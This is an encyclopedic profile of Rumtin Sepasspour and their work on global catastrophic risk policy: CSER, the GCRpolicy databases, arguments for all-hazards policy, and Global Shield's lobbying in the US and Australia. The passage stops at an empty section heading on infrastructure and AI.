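# Rumtin Sepasspour: from Australian government service to advocacy on global catastrophic risk

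## Work in the Australian government and the move into research

Rumtin Sepasspour is an Australian policy specialist who works on global catastrophic risk, the risk of an event that would seriously damage human civilisation worldwide, such as a nuclear war, an extreme pandemic or an AI disaster. They worked for the Australian government as an intelligence analyst and a policy officer, and then became a research affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. They later co-founded Global Shield, an advocacy organisation that tries to get particular laws and policies adopted.

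CSER studies threats on the scale of human extinction and looks for ways to reduce them. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded it in the early 2010s.

### What counts as a global catastrophe

Researchers do not agree on how severe an event must be to count as a global catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review by two CSER researchers for the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council, collects the main definitions. The most widely used one, from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, is serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss as a marker. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation set the threshold at 10% of the world's population. In 2022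 Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply. They wanted a threshold that no past disaster had crossed, and kept the 10% figure for what they call "global decimation", with the Black Death as a possible example.

In a world of about 8 billion people, those lines fall at 10 million, 800 million and 2 billion deaths, so the strictest is 200 times the loosest. Covid-19 falls below the lowest line by the count of about 7 million deaths in Sundaram and Mani's review, but above it by the upper estimate of 20 million. The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 100 million people at the highest estimate, or 5.4% of humanity at the time, which is well short of 10%. In 2014, Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh defined a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state,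 with no numerical threshold.

Existential risk, the narrower term, means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The idea goes back to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. He sorted existential disasters into four classes, and in three of them people or their successors survive, at least for a time, but lose most of their potential. Most writers treat existential risks as the extreme end of global catastrophic risk. Sundaram and Mani do so in their introduction, but their own working definition of global catastrophic risk covers only events from which humanity could recover, which would put existential risks in a separate category.

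Estimates of the danger depend heavily on which category of catastrophe is meant. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six. He put the risk from AI that does not share human aims, the largest contributor, at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and from volcanoes at one in 10,000. Mike Cassidy and Lara Mani later argued that the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century could be as high as one in six, and that figures like Ord's lead funders to neglect volcanoes. An eruption could wreck harvests and trade across the world without ending humanity's prospects, so the two estimates cover different events, and a government deciding whether to fund volcano monitoring would care about both.

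### Two government posts

According to CSER's *Rumtin Sepasspour*, a short undated profile, Sepasspour was an intelligence analyst with Australia's Department of Defence and a policy officer in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The profile doesn't give the dates or order of the two posts. It lists the prime minister's department first, and short biographies often run backwards in time, so the Defence post may well have come earlier, but this is a guess from word order.

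The Department of Defence runs the country's defence jointly with the armed forces and has its own intelligence agencies. One of them, the Defence Intelligence Organisation, assesses foreign military power, and another analyses satellite and other imagery. Analysts in these agencies compare reports from many sources, judge how reliable each one is, and write assessments of what other countries and armed groups can do and may do next. Commanders and ministers then decide how to respond. CSER names only the department, so it is unclear where in it Sepasspour worked or on what subject. Such gaps are common for people who have handled classified material.

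Intelligence work can discourage thinking about catastrophe. Nick Warner, who then headed the Office of National Intelligence, said in an interview quoted by Climate Code Red (2019), a climate advocacy blog, that an assessment agency "doesn't look at worst-case scenarios". He said it tells the government what is happening and what it expects to happen, because a stream of worst cases would alarm people needlessly. Warner's office is separate from the Department of Defence, so his remark describes the wider culture of Australian intelligence assessment and may not apply to Sepasspour's own work.

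Warner reasonably worries that ministers stop listening to an agency that always predicts disaster, but a forecast of the most likely outcome handles rare events badly. *Putting global catastrophic risk on the Australian intelligence community's radar*, an article in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, cites expert estimates that put the chance of nuclear war at around 1% a year. At that rate, an analyst who predicts no nuclear war in the coming year will be right 99 times in 100. But if the risk stays at 1% and each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one nuclear war in the 76 years from 2024 to 2100 is 1 − 0.99⁷⁶, or about 53%, so a series of yearly assessments could miss the danger even if each one was sound.

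The 1% figure covers nuclear war of any size, so it should not be combined directly with the article's figure of roughly five billion deaths, which is what a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could cause within two years. The article also includes a forecast by biological risk experts of an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 100 million people by 2050. A toll of 100 million would be ten times Bostrom and Ćirković's marker but only about an eighth of the 10% line.

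The Strategist article appeared as the government began a 2024 review of its ten intelligence agencies, and urged them to take up global catastrophic risk. According to the article, Australia had no robust national risk assessment (a government's regular, structured review of threats to the country), and it was unclear whether any agency was giving catastrophic risk enough attention. The 2018 law that governs the Office of National Intelligence does not mention the subject. Its suggestions included adding catastrophic risk to the office's legal duties and having the office lead a recurring assessment. If the article was right, the gap remained some years after Warner's interview.

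The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet serves the prime minister and the Cabinet, the senior ministers who decide the government's main policies. Much of its work is coordination. Policy officers there write briefs on other departments' proposals, look for conflicts between them, and prepare the prime minister for meetings. Sepasspour advised on foreign policy and national security, according to *15 minutes in Canberra*, a podcast page from the Perth USAsia Centre, a foreign-policy think tank in Western Australia. "Policy officer" is normally a working-level title for people who draft and advise, while more senior people make the decisions.

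A catastrophe of the kind CSER studies would, almost by definition, fall to a coordinating department. Shahar Avin and colleagues, whose 2018 scheme Sundaram and Mani describe, break a global catastrophe into the critical system it damages, the way the harm spreads, and the failure to prevent or contain it. In their example of a large asteroid, no technology is ready to stop the impact, dust spreads over a wide area, and the dust blocks sunlight and disrupts the world's food supply. In an ordinary government, space or defence officials deal with preventing the impact and agriculture and trade officials deal with the food supply, but none of them is responsible for the whole chain. Planners also tend to prepare for the emergency they have just been through, as a commentary in The Diplomat (2020) observed in the first year of Covid-19. On that view, it would be foolish to plan for another pandemic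 at the expense of everything else.

The two public biographies do not show whether Sepasspour encountered these problems in government or afterwards. Both list the government jobs as background, without connecting them to catastrophic risk.

### Joining a small field

SJ Beard and Phil Torres, whose history Sundaram and Mani follow, trace the field that Sepasspour entered to physicists who feared how their own discoveries would be used. Philosophers such as Bostrom then defined its terms. A third wave, with people from many disciplines, pays more attention to how systems fail and how governments might act. The literature is still small, and authors in the United States and Britain dominate it. A search of the Scopus database up to 2024 found 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk". Sundaram and Mani add that much of the work never reaches a journal and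 circulates as reports, forum posts and shared documents, which an official outside the network would be unlikely to see.

Sepasspour's title at CSER was research affiliate, and CSER lists them among many others with that title. CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, separates affiliates from research associates and research assistants, the usual titles of salaried university researchers. An affiliate has a recognised link with the centre and may earn a living elsewhere. Seth Baum's curriculum vitae, for example, gives the leadership of another organisation as the "primary position" and lists the CSER affiliation, which began in 2017, under other affiliations. It is not clear when Sepasspour's affiliation began, and the title does not show how much time they gave to it.

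An undated CSER profile describes Sepasspour as leading a project to build the capability of the existential and global catastrophic risk research community, with money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The profile uses the present tense, but without a date it doesn't establish when the project began or ended, or whether it was still running in 2026. The fund holds two main grant rounds a year and also makes faster "speculation grants" from budgets controlled by individual volunteers, according to the funding notice *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*. CSER doesn't give the size of Sepasspour's grant or the round it came from, or explain whether building "capability" meant training, contacts with officials or something else. The project aimed to make other researchers more effective, which was an unusual first task for someone new to the field, and one where experience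 inside government could be more useful than a publication record.

Sepasspour also had a tie to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a nonpartisan think tank that Baum leads. Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011 after meeting at a conference on risk analysis, and GCRI describes its role as a bridge between scholarship and professional practice. In 2021 it created a fellowship and named 12 people to the first class. GCRI files that announcement under Sepasspour's name, along with a later report on policies that would reduce several catastrophic risks at once.

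GCRI's *Summary of the 2021 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2021) describes the fellowship as recognition for people who had already contributed significantly in collaboration with the institute. Most of the fellows had come through an open programme that anyone could join by sending a short email. That year 96 people wrote in, and the staff spoke with 81 of them. Eight of the 12 fellows had taken part in the 2021 programme, two had taken part in earlier years, and the other two came by some other route. Sepasspour could belong to any of these groups, and the summary does not single out their contribution. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was also one of the programme's two funders, but such overlaps are ordinary in a field this small, and nothing suggests that the fellowship was connected to Sepasspour's own grant.

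Sepasspour's other role was in Australia, on the board of the Commission for the Human Future. The CSER profile lists the board seat but gives no dates. The Commission's founding chairman was John Hewson, an economist and former leader of the Liberal Party, one of the country's two main parties. Hunter and Hewson (2021) wrote that many Australians experienced interrelated risks firsthand in 2020, after drought, an extraordinary fire season, towns without water and then the pandemic. Hewson later spoke to The Planetary Press as chair of a Council for the Human Future, whose mission was to alert the world to catastrophic risks caused by humans. The two bodies are probably connected, since they have similar names and the same chair, but Sepasspour's seat was on the Commission, and it would be wrong to attribute Hewson's statements for either body to Sepasspour.

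### Explaining catastrophe to officials

Sepasspour discussed the gap between researchers and government as a guest on *15 Minutes in Canberra*. On the podcast, Hayley Channer, a policy fellow at the Perth USAsia Centre, interviewed people from government, universities and business about foreign policy and careers in it. According to the undated episode summary, Sepasspour was a CSER affiliate with a background in the prime minister's department, and explained how they communicate the policy implications of catastrophic risks to a government audience.

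The summary is in the Perth USAsia Centre's words, so it is better evidence of the topic than of Sepasspour's opinions. It first describes the Indo-Pacific's exposure to pandemics, nuclear exchange, climate change and technological risks. It then describes how the relationship between China and the United States could affect biological, technological and environmental dangers, and the roles other countries have in prevention, response and recovery. Australian officials already work on China and the United States, so this framing, whoever chose it, presents catastrophic risk as a new reason to care about familiar work, and they need no prior interest in human extinction to follow it.

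Neither the summary nor the CSER profile gives Sepasspour's reason for leaving government for research, so attributing the move to frustration with short-term thinking in Canberra, for example, would be speculation.

Talking to governments about a risk can also backfire, and in the year of the fellowship GCRI was studying this problem for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) explains that a warning might move officials to reduce the risk, but might equally persuade some of them that the technology was worth having, and governments build AI as well as regulate it. GCRI interviewed a range of knowledgeable people about when and how to raise the subject with policy audiences. It found the question highly complex and was not ready to publish an answer by the end of the year.

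## Proposals for reducing many catastrophic risks at once

In August 2019 CSER published *Managing Global Catastrophic Risks, Part 1: Understand*, a report on why national governments struggle with extreme risks and what they could do about it. Neither CSER's summary nor the University of Cambridge's announcement names an author. Some of the report's themes and wording reappear in projects Sepasspour later worked on.

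### Why governments misjudge extreme risks

CSER put part of the blame on politics. Leaders focus on the short term, or the political system forces them to, and they have little incentive to work on emerging problems, especially those that involve vested interests and hard trade-offs. A minister who pays for a stockpile this year bears the cost at once, while any benefit will probably go to a successor. CSER also criticised the civil service for slowness to take up new issues, poor risk management, a lack of technical expertise and "failure of imagination". The combination of these problems varies by country.

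The remedies differ too. A health ministry that lacks a virologist would still lack one if electoral terms were longer, and hiring one won't help if nobody is required to read the advice. CSER thought that some political systems might need structural reform but that senior officials could begin without it. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, supported the report and said there was no time to wait for such reform.

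The report offers 59 options in five groups. One group covers risk management, including threats that start abroad. A national risk assessment that looked 20 years ahead instead of two would belong in this group. The second covers decision-making, so that law and policy lead someone to act on a warning, for instance by requiring a minister to respond to the assessment in parliament. The third covers what CSER called studying extreme risks "holistically", which would mean examining how a war affects food, trade and disease together. The other two cover better futures analysis (organised work on how the coming decades might unfold) and more scientific capability in government.

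Catherine Rhodes, then CSER's executive director, said few countries were trying to understand these risks. She considered Britain ahead of its peers in risk assessment and horizon scanning (the systematic search for early signs of new threats), but thought it still needed new approaches.

All five groups of options are about understanding risk. A government could adopt every option and be no safer until it acted on what it had learned. CSER planned further reports on mitigation, preparation, response and communication. The 2019 list of hazards was also fairly narrow. It covered tipping points in the climate and in nature, AI, biotechnology, pandemics and nuclear weapons, but not volcanoes, asteroids or solar storms, because CSER was writing about risks driven by people.

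### GCRpolicy and its database

According to the mission statement of the website GCRpolicy, short for Global Catastrophic Risk Policy, major governments should have measures in place by 2030 to understand, prevent, prepare for and respond to global catastrophic risks. The P2P Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risk Policy* reproduces the statement. Two sentences of the site's text match CSER's 2019 summary word for word. The site may have borrowed them, or the same people may have written both.

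Global Catastrophic Risk Policy's *Policy ideas database* (2022) gathered specific recommendations from researchers who study existential risk. It held 257 ideas at an early count. Such a list saves officials and campaigners from searching through the field's scattered reports and forum posts.

The best evidence of Sepasspour's part in the databases is an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. Under a post titled *Release of existential risk research database*, a reader thanks "Rumtin" for the work and offers help with a newsletter. Someone, evidently Rumtin, replies that they would like to promote updates to both the research database and the policy database. The name is rare and Sepasspour works on this subject, so they very likely ran or helped to run both. The exchange doesn't show who founded GCRpolicy or how much of the databases Sepasspour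 compiled. The databases would fit the project on research capability in Sepasspour's CSER profile, but the profile doesn't mention GCRpolicy.

One reader of the companion post, *Release of existential risk policy database*, pointed out that the ideas were listed but not ranked. The reader wanted experts to compare the ideas within each category by impact, tractability and neglectedness, and to note who could push for each one, such as American civil servants.

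The think tank Rethink Priorities took ideas from GCRpolicy for AIPolicyIdeas.com, a collection of AI proposals that the United States might adopt within five to ten years. Sepasspour gave feedback on the collection. Many entries had rough scores on a five-point scale for impact, feasibility and specificity, some of them supplied by a GCRpolicy evaluation team. Nobody assessed the scores rigorously, and they barely reflected the harm a proposal might do. According to the form for new entries, *Submit an Idea to AIPolicyIdeas.com*, GCRpolicy also kept part of its own database private, though people in the field and outside researchers could see that part on request.

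### The argument for all-hazards policy

GCRI's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, which GCRI lists under Sepasspour's name, examines whether one policy could reduce several catastrophic risks at once. Such a policy is called "all-hazards", a term from emergency management, where a city may keep one command centre for floods, fires and storms. A hazard-specific policy, such as asteroid tracking or safety rules for AI models, addresses one source of catastrophe. The report appears in GCRI's news listings after a newsletter of March 2022 and before the summary of a programme that opened in August 2023, so it dates from between the two.

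The argument is that catastrophic risks resemble and affect one another, so some measures reduce several of them at once, but governments tend to make policy for one risk at a time. If so, governments are passing over measures that would do more good for the same money.

In *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Sepasspour (2023) argued that nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics, advanced technologies and space weather resemble each other because geopolitical competition, economic growth and technological advancement drive them all. Space weather, meaning solar storms that can damage satellites and power grids, fits this explanation poorly, since rivalry between states does not cause solar storms. But growth and technology affect how much damage a storm causes, because a more electrified society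 has more to lose.

Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues drew the same distinction more formally in *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023). In their account, a hazard escalates into a global catastrophe when it coincides with a matching vulnerability and exposure. Hazards with unrelated origins can therefore cause catastrophe through the same weakness, such as a food system that depends on a few exporters. They also single out climate change and AI as key factors, so even an analysis across hazards may find that some need more attention than others.

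Risks also affect each other directly. In its March 2022 newsletter, GCRI wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine mattered most for nuclear war but also for climate change, pandemics and AI, through the war and the shifts in world politics around it. An office that worked only on pandemics would have had little reason to study the invasion.

RAND (2024), an American research institute, tested these claims most broadly when it assessed six hazards for the US government: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It concluded that the overall risk was rising. It found factors that affect all six hazards: technological advances, which bring both danger and protection; governance that is often missing, immature or uncoordinated; and poor progress in individual and social development, which makes societies less stable. It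 also found that interactions among the hazards can change the chance of catastrophe.

The same assessment found that the hazards differ greatly in how far their harm would extend and in how good the evidence is, and it recommended fitting risk management to each hazard. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit decades ahead, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk of one. RAND's evidence therefore supports the premise about common causes but doesn't support replacing specialist policies with a general one.

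The claim that governments handle these risks one at a time is mostly right. Most agencies deal with particular hazards, as health ministries do with disease. But national risk assessments already cover many threats in one document, and emergency services use the all-hazards approach for ordinary disasters. Governments fall short on the most extreme risks and on what they do after the assessment. Sepasspour and Courtney Tee returned to this subject in an August 2024 article listed by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), arguing in the title that global threats don't happen in silos and that governments shouldn't manage them separately. They wrote that "the slow, and at times boring work of risk governance" could be the difference between catastrophe and survival.

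Private donors also tend to fund work on one hazard at a time. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) reports that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. The last sum is about a ninth of the total. The comparison is rough because not all the AI grants concerned existential risk, but the field's largest funder spent far more on individual hazards than on work across hazards.

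Before Sepasspour's report, GCRI had argued for studying catastrophic risks together. Its founders, Baum and Barrett, proposed an "integrated assessment" of nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and other risks, to answer questions about the total risk and the opportunities to reduce it. Such an assessment can show where a measure that reduces one risk increases another. For example, nuclear power can reduce climate risk while spreading knowledge and materials useful for weapons, which an assessment of climate policy alone could miss. Analysing the risks together is therefore useful even where no single measure would reduce them all.

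### Food reserves as a test case

In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2024) provide a way to find measures that address several risks at once. If two disasters damage the same critical system in their 2018 scheme, one measure might help with both.

Several kinds of catastrophe could disrupt the food supply. Soot from cities burning in a nuclear war, or sulphur from a very large eruption, would dim sunlight and cut harvests. In a severe pandemic, crops might grow normally, but sick workers and closed borders could keep food from reaching people. A grain reserve would help in all three cases. The World Economic Forum argued similarly in its 2023 global risks report, republished by Marsh McLennan Agency, that because eruptions and war may both disrupt food security, strengthening critical systems would help in many scenarios.

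A food reserve built for one hazard is only partly suited to others. At 2,100 kilocalories a day, the usual planning figure for emergency food aid, a person needs about 0.6 kilograms of dry grain a day, or 220 kilograms a year. A country of 27 million people, roughly Australia's population, would need about 6 million tonnes for each year without harvests or imports. Two years' supply might outlast a volcanic winter, but in some climate models the cold after a full-scale nuclear war lasts up to a decade. In both of these disasters the total matters more than the location, whereas a pandemic reserve has to be close to the people who will eat it.

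Screening orders at companies that make DNA is meant to prevent anyone from buying the parts of a dangerous virus. Unlike storing grain, screening could stop an engineered pandemic before it started, but it would be useless against a volcanic eruption.

A broad measure is better than a hazard-specific one if it is expected to save more lives for the same cost. If hazard *i* has probability *pᵢ* and would kill *Dᵢ* people, and a measure prevents a share *rᵢ* of those deaths, the expected number of lives saved is the sum of *pᵢ* × *Dᵢ* × *rᵢ* over all hazards. For a hazard-specific measure, every term but one is zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nuclear war, eruptions and engineered pandemics each account for 1 million expected deaths. A reserve that prevents 10% of the deaths from each saves 300,000 lives, while screening that halves the pandemic deaths saves 500,000. If the two cost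 the same, screening is the better purchase.

Here, the policy that covers more risks does less about each one. The World Economic Forum's report, in the Marsh McLennan Agency edition, also said that each risk needs its own concerted, customised efforts alongside any principles that apply to all. A defender of all-hazards policy can reply that nobody knows the probabilities well. If the pandemic accounts for only 200,000 expected deaths and the other two hazards for 1.4 million each, the reserve still saves 300,000 lives, but screening now saves only 100,000. The benefit of the broad measure depends less on correctly predicting which disaster is coming. The calculation and the reply are analysis added here, not taken from Sepasspour's report. Together they support using specific measures where the evidence is good and the remedy strong, and broad ones for the remaining uncertainty.

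A reserve also has a political advantage, because a country can store grain for its own people without waiting for anyone else, whereas preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war depends much more on what other countries do. The World Economic Forum's *Responding to global risks* sorts efforts to reduce risk by the cooperation they require, from those that one country can undertake to those that need everyone. It warns that governments may leave others to pay for prevention or preparedness and still enjoy the benefit.

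### Who chooses the hazards

In their paper, Cremer and Kemp make a more basic criticism of the whole field. They argue that its most influential framework, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", mixes the study of human extinction with an ethical view, which most people don't share, about the value of a vast future. They also object to its vague definitions and arbitrary categories of risk. They would separate the ethics from the risk analysis, use better methods of risk assessment, involve a wider range of people and make the field's policy recommendations more democratic.

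All-hazards policy partly addresses the complaint about categories. If a food reserve would help in several kinds of disaster, its value depends less on how researchers distinguish between them, or on whether the worst case is extinction or a billion deaths. People also don't need a theory about the distant future to support a reserve that would keep them fed.

The complaint about democracy is harder to answer. Policy that covers every catastrophe could give a small group of experts influence over farming, health, energy and defence, a broader role than advising on asteroids. A list of ideas drawn from the field, like GCRpolicy's, also carries over any biases the field has. Cremer and Kemp were criticising the wider field, so applying their complaint to all-hazards policy is again this report's analysis. The natural reply is that elected governments make the final choice, through national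 risk assessments and parliaments, and that outsiders can dispute the assessments, but this works only if governments publish them.

### Artificial intelligence

AI is the hardest case for all-hazards policy, because preparing for the consequences of a disaster does little to prevent an AI system from causing one. A grain reserve might help if AI brought down the electricity grid, but it would hardly help against a system that was working to keep control. Ord puts total existential risk this century at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten. If the risks are roughly additive, removing every risk except AI would lower the total from about 17% to 10%, while halving the AI risk alone would lower it to about 12%.

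This objection, too, is analysis, not a published criticism of Sepasspour. It is strongest for existential risk. Preparation matters more for the wider class of global catastrophes, where many people survive and need food, power and medicine. All-hazards policy can also include prevention. If geopolitical competition drives several risks, as Sepasspour wrote, an agreement that eases it could make both nuclear war and a reckless race to build AI less likely. More technical experts in government would help with both AI and pathogens. But a rule requiring companies to test AI models for dangerous abilities before release is specific to one hazard, and no general policy can replace it.

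Sepasspour addressed AI governance separately in another 2023 Bulletin article, "A reality check and a way forward for the global governance of artificial intelligence". The title suggests that the article questions existing plans and offers an alternative, but it doesn't identify those plans. One prominent idea that year was an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. OpenAI's leaders suggested a similar agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

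The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign-policy think tank, argued for several institutions with different members. Some would be new, but most would be existing bodies with wider mandates. Their tasks would include preparing for existential risks from artificial general intelligence.

Since 2023, governments have built something closer to the patchwork. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk*, an opinion piece, lists annual AI summits from Bletchley in Britain to Delhi, the G7's Hiroshima process of 2023, the OECD's voluntary reporting scheme of 2025, a BRICS declaration the same year, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, established in August 2025. None of these can inspect AI developers the way the atomic agency inspects reactors. The piece also criticizes countries for scaling back their own AI regulation during 2025.

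The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, written in January 2026, urged the UN to use the Dialogue to produce a roadmap for turning these scattered efforts into action. It also recommended regional consultations and open written submissions, so that countries that do not build AI would have a say in how it affects them.

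## Global Shield and its work with governments

Global Shield, which Sepasspour co-founded, presses governments to adopt policies that would reduce many catastrophic risks at once. On its page on Idealist, a job and volunteering site, it gives its location as Washington and calls itself the world's first international advocacy organisation devoted to global catastrophic risk. It is separate from the Global Shield against Climate Risks, an insurance and disaster-finance scheme that the G7 and a group of climate-vulnerable countries launched in 2022.

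### Founding and leadership

Global Shield's founding date is uncertain. It was probably lobbying in Washington by early 2024, judging by an entry in ProPublica's database of lobbying disclosures, *Lobbying by Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, Inc. (formerly known as Global Shield)*, which was online by June of that year.

The newsletter is older than Global Shield itself. Reletter's *Global Shield's Newsletter*, a directory page from mid-2026, puts its start four years earlier and counts 69 issues. The page's address still contains the name GCR Policy, so the newsletter probably began under GCRpolicy, the website behind the policy database, and was renamed later. If so, Global Shield grew at least partly out of a project that Sepasspour very likely helped to run.

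Global Shield's monthly briefings from early 2026 open with broad themes. February's starts with the risk lists that institutions publish each new year, March's with the role of middle powers, April's with the many perspectives on catastrophic risk, from economic to ethical, and May's with the slow drivers behind sudden shocks. None of them opens by singling out AI, which Global Shield has discussed much more specifically in its submissions to the Australian government. Reletter lists the author only as Global Shield, so the briefings are not evidence of Sepasspour's own views.

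It isn't established who the other founders were, or whether Jared Brown was one of them. Brown had analysed emergency management for the US Congressional Research Service and then worked on the field's contacts with the US government. Baum's *GCRI Welcomes Special Advisor Jared Brown* introduced him as GCRI's special adviser for government affairs. He held a similar post at the same time at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and other technological risks, and later became its director of US and international policy, according to *Jared Brown*, a profile by the think tank CNAS. Neither biography mentions Global Shield, but they show that people were lobbying on catastrophic risk before it existed. Its claim to be first can therefore only mean that it was the first international organisation devoted to such lobbying.

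Sepasspour's title, start date and current role are also unclear. Their CSER profile doesn't mention Global Shield and may predate it, and the funders' announcements don't name any staff.

### Funding

Founders Pledge, a charity whose entrepreneur members promise part of their wealth to good causes, helped pay for the launch. Its *Reducing global risks* reports a grant of $550,000 from six members and its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. The money met an "urgent funding gap" and let the team continue work it had begun without a secure budget.

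The larger sum came through Open Philanthropy, the American funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It recommended two grants totalling $2.32 million over two years, for work that would begin in the United States and Australia. A notice from Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, mentions only one grant, of $2.17 million over two years. Neither organisation explains the $150,000 difference, but the simplest explanation is a second grant that came after that notice or from a different donor.

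These gifts add up to $2.87 million, about four-fifths of it through Open Philanthropy, which lists the grants under advanced AI and biosecurity. Global Shield's remit is wider and includes nuclear war and severe climate change. The funder's focus can fit within that remit, because a serious national assessment of catastrophic risk would have to cover AI and engineered pandemics too. But a group that depends on one funder has a reason to choose projects that funder will like. AI features heavily in Global Shield's Australian work, while engineered pandemics hardly appear. The prominence of AI is weak evidence that the money shaped the agenda, because anyone writing about infrastructure in 2025 would probably have given AI a lot of space.

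### From research to lobbying

CSER also wants governments to use its work. Rios Rojas (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, describes how the centre has developed methods to give its research more effect on policy. But a research centre mainly produces knowledge, and CSER left governments to choose among the options in its 2019 report. An advocacy organisation picks a measure, finds the official or legislator who could adopt it, supplies wording and keeps asking. Global Shield Australia did this in its *Submission to the Consultation on the Independent Review* (2025), which ends with a draft section 60A for Australia's law on critical infrastructure.

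Some of Global Shield's work in the United States is on the public record because lobbyists there must register and file quarterly updates. ProPublica lists four lobbyists, at least three of whom had worked in parts of government that Global Shield needed to persuade. One had been chief of staff to a Michigan congressman. Another had run individual and community preparedness at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and spent time with the Senate's homeland security committee. A third had worked on congressional and public affairs at the State Department. They registered to lobby on emergency planning and global catastrophic risk management.

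The client's name in the database includes "formerly known as Global Shield", which probably reflects a change in paperwork. Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs is a Californian charity that acts as a fiscal sponsor, lending its legal status to projects and handling their money. Global Shield kept its own name in public.

### The American law and who can take credit for it

The law at the centre of Global Shield's American work almost certainly predates the organisation. In 2022 Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced a bill for an interagency task force to study how the government should prepare for global catastrophes. Kaushik (2022) argued for it in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, published on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. Covid-19 had cost the United States more than $16 trillion, Kaushik wrote, while the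 White House thought $65 billion would help to prevent the next pandemic. On those figures, the spending would more than pay for itself if it lowered the chance of one such pandemic by half a percentage point. Kaushik expected some people to call the task force unnecessary bureaucracy, and replied that the stakes were too high to take chances.

Congress passed a version of the bill as the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, part of the annual defence legislation that became law in December 2022. Global Shield Australia notes that the Act required the federal government to assess the global catastrophic and existential risks of the next 30 years. The government also had to update its emergency plans to protect civilians in catastrophic incidents. The Department of Homeland Security had a year to send Congress its first report.

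In September 2024 Global Shield hosted a policy summit on how to implement the Act. Members of Congress and representatives of FEMA and RAND attended, according to Founders Pledge. RAND announced its assessment of six catastrophic hazards in a newsletter of 31 October 2024, and the Department of Homeland Security based its report to Congress on that work.

Founders Pledge has given two accounts of Global Shield's part in this. The more cautious one says only that RAND's assessment came out after the summit. In a fundraising appeal, *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*, Founders Pledge says that Global Shield "has already driven Congressional action, leading to RAND's assessment". If this means that the assessment exists because of Global Shield, it is almost certainly wrong. Congress had ordered an assessment almost two years before the summit, and RAND could not have researched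 six hazards and put the results through peer review in the few weeks between the summit and publication. In its acknowledgements, RAND also thanks FEMA staff for advice on the federal government's most pressing questions, as one would expect of a study required by law.

Global Shield may still have affected how the assessment was handled and received. The assessment missed its legal deadline in December 2023, and a department finds it harder to neglect an overdue report when lobbyists and members of Congress are asking about it. The summit may also have led some people in Congress to read the report. These effects are plausible, but the credit given to Global Shield comes from Founders Pledge, which had paid for the organization's launch and was asking for donations.

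Its other claim is easier to believe. Founders Pledge reports that Global Shield worked with Congress to mandate a new review of continuity of operations plans, which set out how federal agencies would keep working through a disaster. It considers the current plans outdated. No earlier law accounts for the new mandate, and the subject matches the lobbying registration. But Founders Pledge doesn't identify the legislation or its sponsors, and a statement from a sponsor would be much stronger evidence. The review also may not lead agencies to improve their plans.

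### The Australian intelligence review

It is unclear whether Global Shield produced the article in The Strategist that asked Australia's 2024 intelligence review to consider catastrophic risk. The author listing *Greg Sadler* dates it to 18 October 2023 and credits it to Sadler, alongside pieces mostly about AI and national security. The text uses "our view", so Sadler may have had a co-author, but nothing identifies that person as Sepasspour or links the article to Global Shield.

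Its more ambitious proposals, beyond a change in the law, were for the Office of National Intelligence to set up a mission on extreme global threats and lead a working group with Australia's Five Eyes intelligence partners, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The first assessments would cover the effect of AI on nuclear stability, AI-enabled cyber weapons, autonomous weapons, solar storms and engineered pathogens. The domestic security service would watch for terrorists who might use AI or biotechnology.

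Heather Smith and Richard Maude led the review, and the government released a public version with 67 recommendations in March 2025. There is no sign that the article influenced them. In August 2025, Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs’ Consultation on Horizon 2* (2025) still described the country as lacking a national risk assessment. An intelligence agency could have written a secret one, but that would be of little use to the power companies and hospitals that have to prepare.

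The Strategist's *Burying its head in the sand, Australia is worryingly complacent* (2025) similarly argues that the government has many emergency plans but keeps them separate from one another and aims them at everyday disasters. Between 2005 and 2022, the federal government spent A$24.5 billion on disasters, 98% of it on relief and recovery. The remaining 2%, about A$490 million, amounts to less than A$30 million a year for reducing risk in advance.

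### Infrastructure and AI in Australia

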